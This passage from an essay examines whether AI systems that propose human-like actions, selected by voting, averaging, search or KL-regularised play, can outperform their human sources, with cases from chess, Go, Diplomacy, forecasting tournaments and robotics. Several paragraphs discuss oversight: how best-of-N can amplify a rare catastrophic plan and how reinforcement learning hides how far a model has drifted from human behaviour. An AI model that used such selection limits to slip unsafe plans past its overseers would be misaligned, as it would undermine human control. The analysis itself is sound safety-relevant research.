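The finished programs may still be human-like in the sense that a person could have written them. The ICPC problem that no university team solved was to fill a set of reservoirs through a network of ducts as quickly as possible. Gemini solved it by giving each reservoir a priority, finding the best flow for any given priorities, and then searching for the priorities that constrained the flow most. Each step uses a standard technique, and a strong contestant could follow the argument. By contrast, Sakana AI reports that its agent, which won an AtCoder optimization contest against 804 people, found a new algorithm that beat the organizers' intended solution. The organizers evidently hadn't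 thought of this algorithm, though another person might have.

Being able to follow a program may matter more to an overseer than how the model learned to write it, but it gives less protection than sampling from a model of humans. Best-of-N makes any output at most N times more likely. That limit is reassuring only if harmful outputs are rare to begin with, and there is some reason to expect this from a model of ordinary programmers. Reinforcement learning can make a high-reward output far more likely, and an overseer cannot tell from a readable program how much training has changed the model.

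AlphaCode 2, with an estimated rating of about 1650, is still the closest thing to a large-scale test of human-like proposals. OpenAI's o1 reached 1673 without hand-designed selection, and o3 was about a thousand points higher. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from different contests and the models differ. It also doesn't settle whether a model trained only on human text could eventually produce o3's solutions (see "Whether reinforcement learning solves problems that sampling cannot"). A fairer test would give such a model GenCorrect's thousand programs per problem and five rounds of feedback, and compare it with a reward-trained model of the same size.

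## Pooling the judgement of chess players and forecasters

The selectors in the programming contests tried to find the best program in the pool. Voting selects the most common answer instead, so nobody has to judge quality. This makes voting attractive for tasks that have no tests and no reliable reward model, but it changes which answers a system can return.

Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has probability

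Σ C(101, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(101−k), summed from k = 51 to k = 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certainly right if p is above one half and almost certainly wrong if p is below it. A perfect selector would almost never fail in either case, because it needs only one right answer among the 101.

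When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes. If 30% of people give the right answer and the rest divide evenly among ten wrong ones, each wrong answer gets 7%, and the right answer wins. Voting therefore removes errors that differ from person to person, but not the errors people share.

Voting also discards good ideas that few people have. If only three of the two hundred hospital managers would think of the best plan, a good selector could still pick it out of a large set of drafts, but a vote would favour a more familiar plan, such as putting the senior nurse at the front door. AlphaCode in effect used a vote when it submitted programs from the largest groups first, and this did no better than random choice on olympiad problems, where correct programs were rare.

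This conservatism has a safety advantage. Best-of-N can make a catastrophic one-in-a-billion plan up to N times as likely, whereas a vote among many drafts would almost never choose it. But if most managers share a dangerous habit, such as running the department with too little spare capacity, the vote would almost always repeat it.

### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model that only imitates people can play chess better than all the people it imitates. They trained models with 50 million parameters to continue the written records of human games from Lichess, a free chess site. The three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They received no ratings, rules or board positions, and had to learn chess from lines of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3".

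Zhang and colleagues first prove that, under certain assumptions, plain imitation cannot beat the best expert. Let f_i(y|x) be the probability that expert i plays move y in position x. If each of k experts is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, a perfect imitator learns their average,

f(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x).

The imitator's expected result is then the average of the experts' expected results, so it cannot exceed the best expert's. Suppose three players choose moves that give them, on average, a 50%, 45% and 40% chance of winning. An imitator that copies each of them a third of the time has a 45% chance. More data or a larger network would not help, since the proof is already for an imitator with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

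Lowering the temperature gets around this limit because the model no longer reproduces the average. If 40% of players find the good move in a position and the other 60% split evenly among six blunders, the model plays the good move 40% of the time at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises the good move to 73%. At 0.25 it reaches 98%, and near zero the model plays it almost every time. Lowering the temperature in effect takes a vote among the players in the training data, and the good move wins even though most of them would have blundered.

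Sampling at very low temperature only approximates a vote here, because these models write moves one character at a time. If 45% of players would move a knight, split about evenly among three squares, and 40% would make the same queen move, the model first writes the letter for a knight. It then plays a move that only about 15% of players would have chosen.

A vote can also combine specialists. Suppose that in endgames one player always finds the right move, while another picks at random among 20 legal moves. Averaged over the two, the right move has a probability of 52.5% and every other move 2.5%, so the right move wins the vote. If the players' roles are reversed in the opening, the low-temperature model plays both phases well and beats either player. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which depends on the non-specialists' errors being random.

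To measure the models' strength, the researchers had each one play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. The first model was therefore nearly 500 rating points above the best player it imitated, enough to score more than 90% of the points in a match. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the best players in its training data.

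Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model with the weakest teachers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning after each move, as estimated by Stockfish, by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. This fits the idea that weak players make reasonable moves until one blunder decides the game, and that different players blunder in different ways. A weak player might well choose any one of the model's moves, but no player rated 1000 avoids blunders so consistently for a whole game.

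Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the model with the strongest teachers to a lack of diversity. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same does not hold between 1500 and 2000. Players rated 1500 presumably make the same mistakes as each other because they lack the same knowledge. In support, the researchers found that moves varied less in the dataset with the higher rating limit, though they could measure this only in positions that came up more than a hundred times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game.

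Three datasets are also too few to rule out another explanation. A small model that must track the board from text alone may be unable to play much above 1500, however strong the players whose games it is trained on. Training a larger model on the same games by players rated up to 1500 would help distinguish the two explanations.

In either case, the result beats the best person imitated but is far below the best human players. WebGPT's experiment did not test whether the model could beat the best person it imitated. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

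### Teachers who know different things

The proof that plain imitation cannot outperform the experts it learns from assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Real people write more about what they know, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this alone can be enough for a model to beat its teachers.

If a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, each scores 60% on an even mixture of questions. If they write equally often about both fields, a plain imitator also scores 60%. But if each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the imitator is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time, even at temperature 1. Abreu and colleagues prove that an imitator of two experts can beat both this way only if, on the whole, the better-informed expert writes more of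 the text.

They tested these ideas on a network of invented facts about fictional people and places, so the model could not have encountered them before. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs the experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts, as the proof predicts.

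That jump from 20% to 80% overstates how much voting helps, because the simulation assigned each expert's false beliefs independently. About 20 experts agreed on the true answer to any question, while the other 80 were split among many false ones. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a vote returns the misconception. The questions in TruthfulQA, where WebGPT did worse than people, were designed around such beliefs. Abreu and colleagues' experiments on specialization address this problem by letting experts write more about what they know. Even when each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts, the model could become highly accurate if there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own subjects.

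A model may also answer questions that none of the experts it learned from could. If one expert writes that a certain engineer works for a certain company, and another writes where the company has its headquarters, a model that learns to chain such facts can name the city where the engineer's employer is based. Abreu and colleagues argue that this can happen when chaining facts is simpler for the model to learn than memorizing each combined answer. Voting could not produce such an answer, because no expert gave it. In the hospital, the model might produce a plan that combines a nurse's knowledge of patient flow with a laboratory manager's knowledge of testing times.

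### Kasparov versus the World

In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. After each of Kasparov's moves, four young players recruited as official analysts had 12 hours to recommend a reply. The public then had 18 hours to discuss the position on an online forum and vote, and the team played the move with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and later said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

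In an earlier game of this type, in 1996, Kasparov's rival Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd of internet voters. Microsoft, which hosted the 1999 game, added the analysts, the forum and the slow pace to prevent another easy win. Comparing two games against different opponents proves little, but the record of the 1999 game shows how much these additions mattered.

The clearest example is the team's tenth move, a queen move that no one had played in any recorded game. One of the analysts, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, found it and persuaded a fellow analyst to recommend it too. After much discussion on the forum had spread the idea, the move won 53% of the vote. If 50,000 people had voted without talking to each other, they would almost certainly have missed it.

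Krush then maintained a shared tree of analysis, to which the forum added suggestions and refutations. Much stronger players, including the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, began sending in ideas. On move 18, Khalifman's subtle pawn move won the vote by 43% to 35%, although all three other analysts had recommended something else. The voters followed Krush's recommendation on every move from 10 to 50.

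Voting still removed scattered errors. On move 46, for example, 9% of voters chose a tempting blunder that would have lost at once. But Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are independent, and these voters increasingly relied on the same analysis. On move 54, Krush and others on the forum recommended giving up a pawn, and the team did so. Later computer analysis showed that this turned a drawn position into a lost one. Another analyst had recommended a move that would have held the draw.

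The team also had help from chess engines, so the game is a poor test of human voting alone. Volunteers used engines to check lines for most of the game, but the engines of 1999 were useless in the final stage, with two queens and only a few pawns left. The World Team played far better than its average member could have, but it didn't beat the best player in the world, even with grandmasters, engines and days for each move.

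### Why averaging forecasts works

Chess players have to choose one move, but people who estimate a number can also average their answers. Suppose three people forecast how many patients will come to the emergency department tomorrow. Their forecasts are 80, 110 and 170, which average 120. If 130 patients arrive, the forecasters were off by 50, 20 and 40, while the average was off by 10.

A short calculation explains the gain. Let e_i be forecaster i's error. The variance of any set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, so

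(average of e_i)² = average of e_i² − variance of e_i.

The left side is the squared error of the averaged forecast. Since every error is a forecast minus the same true value, the errors have the same variance as the forecasts. This gives

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

In the example, the average squared error is (2,500 + 400 + 1,600)/3 = 1,500. The forecasts differ from their mean by −40, −10 and 50, so their variance is (1,600 + 100 + 2,500)/3 = 1,400. The difference is 100, which is the square of the mean forecast's error of 10.

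The equation guarantees that the average's squared error is no larger than that of a typical member of the crowd, and that for the same individual accuracy, more disagreement gives the average a bigger advantage. It doesn't guarantee that the average beats the best member. If 110 patients had arrived, the average would again have been off by 10, but one forecaster would have been exactly right. Averaging also doesn't remove a shared bias. If all three forecasters had overlooked a football match that brings in another 30 patients, the average would have left out those patients too.

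An average can be an answer that no one proposed, like the forecast of 120 in the example, whereas best-of-N and voting always return one of the proposals. This hardly matters for forecasts, because a person could easily have given a number between the others. It matters more for plans. If half the managers want a new entrance on the north side of a building and half want it on the south side, averaging the two locations would put the entrance in the middle of the building, where it would be useless.

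Averaging can also be too cautious. Suppose three forecasters start at even odds that a strike will happen, and each then sees a different piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Someone who had all three pieces, and knew they were independent, would multiply the three odds of 7 to 3 together to get about 93%. The average stays at 70% because it combines only the forecasters' conclusions, not their evidence. Discussion can do better here, as the World Team's forum did for chess.

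### Human crowds and pooled language models

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier research in which a crowd's forecast was often more accurate than those of the vast majority of its members. Taking the median forecast works surprisingly well, and some benefit remains even when the forecasts are correlated. But a few individuals may still do better than the crowd.

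Schoenegger and colleagues then built a crowd of twelve language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several smaller ones. They asked each model three times for a probability on each of 31 yes-or-no questions from a public tournament, within 48 hours of the question opening. The questions covered subjects such as interest rates, conflict in the Middle East and air quality in India. The models' median forecasts did not differ significantly in accuracy from those of a human crowd that included 925 people over the tournament. In an earlier study, GPT-4 alone had not done significantly better than answering 50% every time.

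With only 31 questions, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two crowds. The models' forecasts averaged well above 50%, although the questions resolved "yes" and "no" about equally often, so the models evidently shared a bias toward "yes" that pooling could not remove. In a second experiment, showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median made their forecasts 17% to 28% more accurate. Averaging the human and machine forecasts instead worked even better, as one would expect if people and models make different mistakes.

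More recent tournaments show how much the quality of a team's members matters. In early 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus ran a competition for forecasting bots and compared them with a team of ten of its professional forecasters. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The best bot scored −4.51 alone, while the median forecasts of teams of two to ten top bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined, and adding more bots, up to the full 173, brought no improvement.

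The pattern was stronger in the summer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for a team of the ten best bots and −12.08 for a team of all 274. The crowd-error equation may explain the difference. Adding a weak forecaster to an average increases the variance, which reduces the crowd's error, but also increases the average squared error, and beyond a certain point the second effect is larger. The equation applies only roughly here because forecasts on yes-or-no questions were pooled by taking the median. A developer who pools forecasts therefore still needs a selector to decide whose forecasts to include, though the selector can use past accuracy instead of judging each new answer.

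### AI and the best human forecasters in 2026

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about future events. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, still showed superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) modestly ahead of the best language model tested.

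The comparison came from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model study their reasoning before it gives a final probability. It therefore pools the models' reasoning as well as their probabilities. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, though by too little to rule out chance.

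The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses statistical adjustments to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. It cites research from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Like the World Team without its forum, a median of forecasts from people working alone leaves out the discussion in which one person's good idea can change everyone else's mind.

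Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems may be copying the market prices they can see. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, examined the entrants with enough resolved market questions and found that 442 scored worse than the price supplied with the question. None reliably beat it, not even Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, which came closest. A market price already pools the judgement of many traders, so an AI that only matches the price has matched a human crowd by using the crowd's own forecast.

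Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having its professionals answer the same questions as the bots during each tournament, and it hides their forecasts from the bots. The team of top bots scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals kept more of a lead over individual bots. Nine of the ten ranked above every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

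Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to the public. In August they held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville now credits their progress largely to the amount of research they can do. In half an hour, a model can complete work that would take de Neufville a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

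Pooling explains only a small part of this improvement. In the spring tournament, combining the top bots gained roughly 2.5 points over the best single bot. The team gained nearly 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and it was pooled in both tournaments. The questions differed, so the exact gain is uncertain, but better models and better research clearly mattered much more than pooling. Many of those models had also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so their success is weak evidence of how far a pool of pure imitators could go.

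A hospital manager who wanted to use such forecasters as a selector would instead need conditional forecasts, which estimate how much the wait would fall if a senior nurse moved to the front door and under each of the other plans. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are also harder to check, because the manager will carry out only one plan and never see how the others would have turned out.

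## Go and Diplomacy programs guided by predicted human moves

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo took candidate moves from a model of human players and chose among them by looking ahead and comparing the positions they led to. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. By the end of 2017, DeepMind had a much stronger program that had learned without any human games. In the board game Diplomacy, however, programs played better when they stayed close to human play.

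### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can come close to checking every continuation.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how AlphaGo narrowed down the moves to consider by using a policy network to propose human-like ones. They trained the network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. In positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time.

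The selector estimated who would win from a given position, without using human judgments of the position. Half of the estimate came from a value network, which the researchers trained on the results of 30 million games that a version of the policy network, improved by reinforcement learning, played against itself. The other half came from playing the game quickly to the end with a cruder model of human moves.

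Before each move, AlphaGo ran many simulations. In each one, it started from the current position and repeatedly followed the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of times AlphaGo has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant, which the researchers set to 5. The second term is a bonus for moves that people are likely to play and that AlphaGo has rarely tried. When the simulations end, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

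Suppose the policy network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B a probability of 1 in 10,000. Simulations of A keep averaging 0.1, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning, and B starts with an average of 0. After 1,000 simulations of A, its score is 0.1 + 5 × 0.5 × (√1,000)/1,001, or 0.18, while B's is 5 × 0.0001 × √1,000, or 0.016. As the simulations add up, A's bonus shrinks and B's grows. After about 50,000 simulations, both scores are close to 0.11, and AlphaGo tries B for the first time.

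If B does badly on its first try, the search takes even longer to try it again. If B's simulations average 0.3, a 65% chance of winning, it scores far above A and receives almost every further simulation. After roughly another 50,000 simulations, B is the most-tried move, so AlphaGo plays it.

AlphaGo also adjusted its predictions so that its search would try unlikely moves sooner. The version that played the European champion Fan Hui raised each predicted probability to the power 0.67, which is equivalent to a temperature of about 1.5. A probability of 1 in 10,000 would become something like 1 in 1,000, and the search would first try B earlier, after roughly 1,000 simulations.

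### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee became famous. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, in a statement reproduced by History of Information. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move must have had a very high action value (the Q in the formula) to overcome such a low probability. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) reported that several of AlphaGo's moves in that game surprised the expert commentators. DeepMind quotes Lee as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

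Whether move 37 counts as a human-like proposal depends on how many samples the system draws. Ten thousand draws from an accurate model of human players would include it about 63% of the time, so best-of-N sampling could have reached it with a large but feasible amount of computation. A system that sampled only from the most likely moves would never have proposed it. Such moves are also unusually easy to reach in Go because, unlike the possible plans for a hospital, the legal moves can all be listed. A program can then use the human model only to decide which moves to examine first.

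The same statement gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match. The figure describes what a strong player would typically do, and the best players sometimes choose other moves.

Playing move 37 required selecting it as well as proposing it. A human overseer who saw it in a list of candidates might well have rejected it, since it surprised the experts watching the game. AlphaGo could choose it because its selector had learned from the results of millions of games.

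### Imitation, search and self-play

Silver, Huang and colleagues also tested AlphaGo with parts removed, on a rating scale that put Fan Hui at 2908. The policy network alone rated 1517. Adding search and quick playouts, but no value network, raised the rating to 2416. This version had learned only from human games, so using search to select moves added about 900 points. This version would still have lost to Fan Hui more than nine times in ten. Adding the value network, which had learned from self-play, raised the single-machine program to 2890.

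Good proposals mattered just as much. When the researchers replaced the policy network with a much simpler predictor of human moves, the full program's Elo rating fell from 2890 to 2077. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than the chess computer Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Going from 8 graphics processors to 280 helped less, adding about 280 points.

The researchers had also improved the policy network by reinforcement learning, and the improved version won over 80% of its games against the original. Yet AlphaGo played better when the original, human-imitating network proposed the moves. The researchers thought this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. WebGPT's researchers later had the same problem.

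*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) then introduced AlphaGo Zero, in which DeepMind changed almost everything at once. The program started from random play and learned only from games against itself. In each position, its network proposed moves and search chose among them. The researchers then trained the network to predict the winner and to propose the moves that search had chosen, so the next round of search started from better proposals. The table lists the main versions in order of their use of human games.

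| Program | Use of human games | Rating | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Trained the proposing network | 3144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Trained the proposing network | 3739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Starting point for reinforcement learning | 4858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

An earlier and smaller version of Zero, trained for three days, had beaten AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. It used 4 of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Without search, the final version's network was rated 3055, close to the rating of the full program that had defeated Fan Hui. As with OpenAI's o3, training had enabled the model itself to do much of the selection that had previously required a separate step.

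Zero's network was also worse at predicting human moves. A network of the same design trained on human moves predicted 54.3% of the moves in professional games, while Zero's smaller network predicted 49.0% and its larger one 51.3%. Zero had never seen a human game and could beat anyone, yet it still picked the professional's move about half the time, and the stronger version did so slightly more often than the weaker one. Some of the difference came from new ideas. During training, Zero discovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, but it later favored variations that nobody had known.

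### How much did dropping human games add?

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee does not measure how much human game data held AlphaGo Lee back, because the two programs also differ in their networks, training and search.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the effect of network design separately. They trained four networks on the same self-play games from AlphaGo Zero and gave each the same search. A newer type of network added over 600 rating points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Network design alone could therefore be worth around 1,200 points, most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

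AlphaGo Master used the same kind of network, search and reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games, and it kept some hand-designed features and the quick playouts. Master was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and Zero was rated only 327 points above Master. Removing human knowledge therefore accounts for at most 327 points of Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee, and possibly fewer, since the researchers don't say whether Master's network was as large as Zero's or trained for as long.

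DeepMind also trained a player with AlphaGo Zero's network design only on human games. It was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that self-play works better than learning from human games in Go. It is weaker evidence about human-like proposals, because the losing player had also learned from human games how to judge positions. The most informative comparison would include a player that combined Zero's network design, proposals trained only on human moves, and a value network trained on self-play, but DeepMind didn't report one.

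Master doesn't fill this gap, because reinforcement learning had changed its proposals, which no longer came from a model of human play. AlphaGo Lee remains the best evidence on human-like proposals in Go. It used them to beat one of the best players in the world, but it was far weaker than the program DeepMind had a year and a half later.

### Why Diplomacy is different

Diplomacy is a game for seven players, each commanding a European power in the years before the First World War. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. One player's army can support another's attack, and a player whom nobody supports rarely makes much progress. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

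Strong play in Go works against any opponent, because the two players have opposed interests and an unexpected reply can be no better for the opponent than the best one. In Diplomacy, a move that relies on a neighbour's support is excellent or disastrous depending on whether the support comes. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, compare this to a four-way stop, where a self-driving car has to follow human drivers' convention even if a fleet of such cars would have settled on another.

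Programs that learn Diplomacy mainly by playing against themselves develop their own conventions. Jacob and colleagues tested two of these programs and found they predicted only 29% and 38% of human orders. When earlier researchers used reinforcement learning to improve a program trained to imitate people, its cooperation with other players broke down.

### The piKL rule

Jacob and colleagues wanted a program that would look for good moves without straying far from human ones. Let h(a) be the probability that a person plays action a, according to a model trained on human games, and let v(a) be the estimated value of the action. The program chooses its own probabilities π(a) to maximize

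Σ π(a) v(a) − λ Σ π(a) log( π(a) / h(a) ).

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the KL divergence from human play, and λ sets the price of each nat. To find the maximum, take the derivative with respect to each π(a), with a multiplier μ to keep the probabilities adding up to one, and set it to zero:

v(a) − λ log( π(a) / h(a) ) − λ − μ = 0.

Solving for π(a), and collecting everything that is the same for all actions into one constant, gives

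π(a) ∝ h(a) · exp( v(a) / λ ).

piKL is short for policy-regularized search with a KL penalty. In Diplomacy, each action's value depends on what the other players do, so the program applies the rule to all seven players over many rounds and averages the results.

In the example below, a player has three possible orders, and the value is the share of the game the player can expect to win.

| Order | Human probability | Value | Chosen at λ = 0.1 | Chosen at λ = 0.01 |
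|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | 60% | 0.20 | 47% | 0.2% |
| Support a neighbour | 39% | 0.25 | 51% | 21% |
| Surprise attack | 1% | 0.30 | 2% | 79% |

At λ = 0.1, the program plays much like a person with slightly better judgement. At λ = 0.01, it usually makes the attack that people almost never make. An action that people are ten times less likely to take needs an extra 2.3λ of value for the program to choose it equally often. An order that people never give has zero probability at any λ.

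The penalty is a weaker safeguard when λ is smaller. If action values range from 0 to 1, the piKL rule can make an action up to e^(1/λ) times as likely as the human model predicts, compared with N times for best-of-N. That factor is about 22,000 for λ = 0.1 and practically unlimited for λ = 0.001.

### What selection added in Diplomacy

In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues' program sampled up to 30 of the most likely sets of orders for each player from the human model and searched only among those. Its value network had also learned from human games. This is very close to the hospital scheme, except that a search algorithm replaces the overseer.

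For each game, the researchers drew seven programs at random from a pool of eight, so an average player would score 14.3%. The human model alone scored 7.9%. Ordinary search over its proposals raised the score to 31.3%, and piKL at λ = 0.001 raised it to 32.9%. A few human-like proposals therefore contained enough good orders to roughly quadruple the score. The further gain from piKL is small and could be partly chance, since each score has a standard error of 0.7 points.

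The effect on human-likeness was clearer. At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders as well as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that model. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than ordinary search in that test and also predicted human orders better.

All of those opponents were programs. Meta tested two successors against people in 2022. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, by Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, introduced Diplodocus, which kept a penalty for departing from human play during reinforcement learning. It also used a range of λ values instead of one. Two versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both averaged a higher score than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on a rating that accounts for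 the opposition.

Cicero played the full game, in which players negotiate in writing. Meta's *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes how it chose moves using a form of piKL. A language model trained on human players' messages then wrote candidate messages to fit the plan, and filters rejected bad ones. In 40 games of an anonymous online league, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

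Cicero scored far above the average human player, and Diplodocus finished ahead of nearly everyone in its tournament, but neither program faced a field of the world's best players. Both had also learned from self-play, with a penalty for straying from human play, so they did more than imitate people. The tournaments don't show how much of their success came from staying close to human play, because neither included an otherwise identical program without the penalty.

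Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate and see everyone's cards except their own, raises the same problem as Diplomacy. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), the researchers always based the penalty on how far the program departed from the original model of human players. If they had updated that model along with the program, many small changes could have moved the program away from the conventions its human partners relied on.

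### The same search in chess and Go

AlphaGo's selection formula also keeps a program close to human play if P(a) comes from a model of people. The larger c is, the more the program follows the human probabilities rather than the estimated values. Jacob and colleagues used this formula to test whether a little search makes a program play more or less like a human. For chess they used Maia, networks that imitate Lichess players at particular ratings, and for Go they used a network trained on 73,000 professional games. Each program ran only 50 simulations per move.

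Search improved the prediction of human moves in both chess and Go. For Maia's model of chess players rated about 1900, accuracy rose from 53.2% without search to 54.3% at c = 2, then fell to 52.4% at c = 0.5. In Go, it rose from 57.8% to 58.5%, then fell to 57.1%. With well-chosen settings, the programs with search also won more than 85% of their games against the networks without search.

A modest amount of selection therefore made the programs play more like humans. This is probably because strong players think ahead, while an imitator that only reacts to the position doesn't. In chess, accuracy rose by 0.2 points for players rated 1100 and by 1.1 points for those rated 1900, which fits this explanation. Maia's strongest model also plays worse than the people it imitates, while its weakest plays better than the people it imitates, much like the chess models in *Transcendence*. Search could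 make up some of the strongest model's deficit, although Jacob and colleagues didn't play their programs against people.

Past that point the two goals diverge. As c falls, the program gives more weight to its own estimates and moves away from human play. In Go, this makes the program stronger if its estimates are good. After millions of games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero judged positions better than any person, so favouring human moves would mostly have led it away from better ones.

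In Diplomacy, the penalty for departing from human play improves the estimates themselves. An order's value depends on how the other players respond, and the program predicts those responses more accurately if it assumes that they will act like people. Human players can also cooperate more easily with a program whose moves they recognize. The penalty may also have helped by keeping the program from relying on poor estimates. The value network in Jacob and colleagues' program had learned only from human games, so its estimates were probably least reliable for orders that people seldom give. This last benefit would shrink as the estimates improved, but the benefits to prediction and cooperation would last as long as the other players were human.

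Running an emergency department is more like Diplomacy than Go. A plan is worth less than the planner might calculate if it works only when nurses, doctors and ambulance crews all do something unfamiliar at the right moment.

### The price of human-like movement

Robotics offers a more direct measure of how much performance an AI loses when restricted to human-like actions. In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robotic hand to open a door, hammer a nail, turn a pen and move a ball. Their method, HiMAQ, first compresses recordings of people doing these tasks into a small set of typical movements, each eight or nine time steps long. The hand then learns by reinforcement learning, but it can choose only among these movements, adjusted to its current position. HiMAQ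 is an improved version of MAQ, which Guo and colleagues published in 2025.

The table gives the average success rate over the four tasks for three reinforcement learning algorithms, with and without the restriction. A model that only imitated the recordings succeeded 11% of the time.

| Algorithm | Unrestricted | MAQ | HiMAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPD | 68% | 52% | 61% |
| IQL | 14% | 39% | 68% |
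| SAC | 19% | 28% | 32% |

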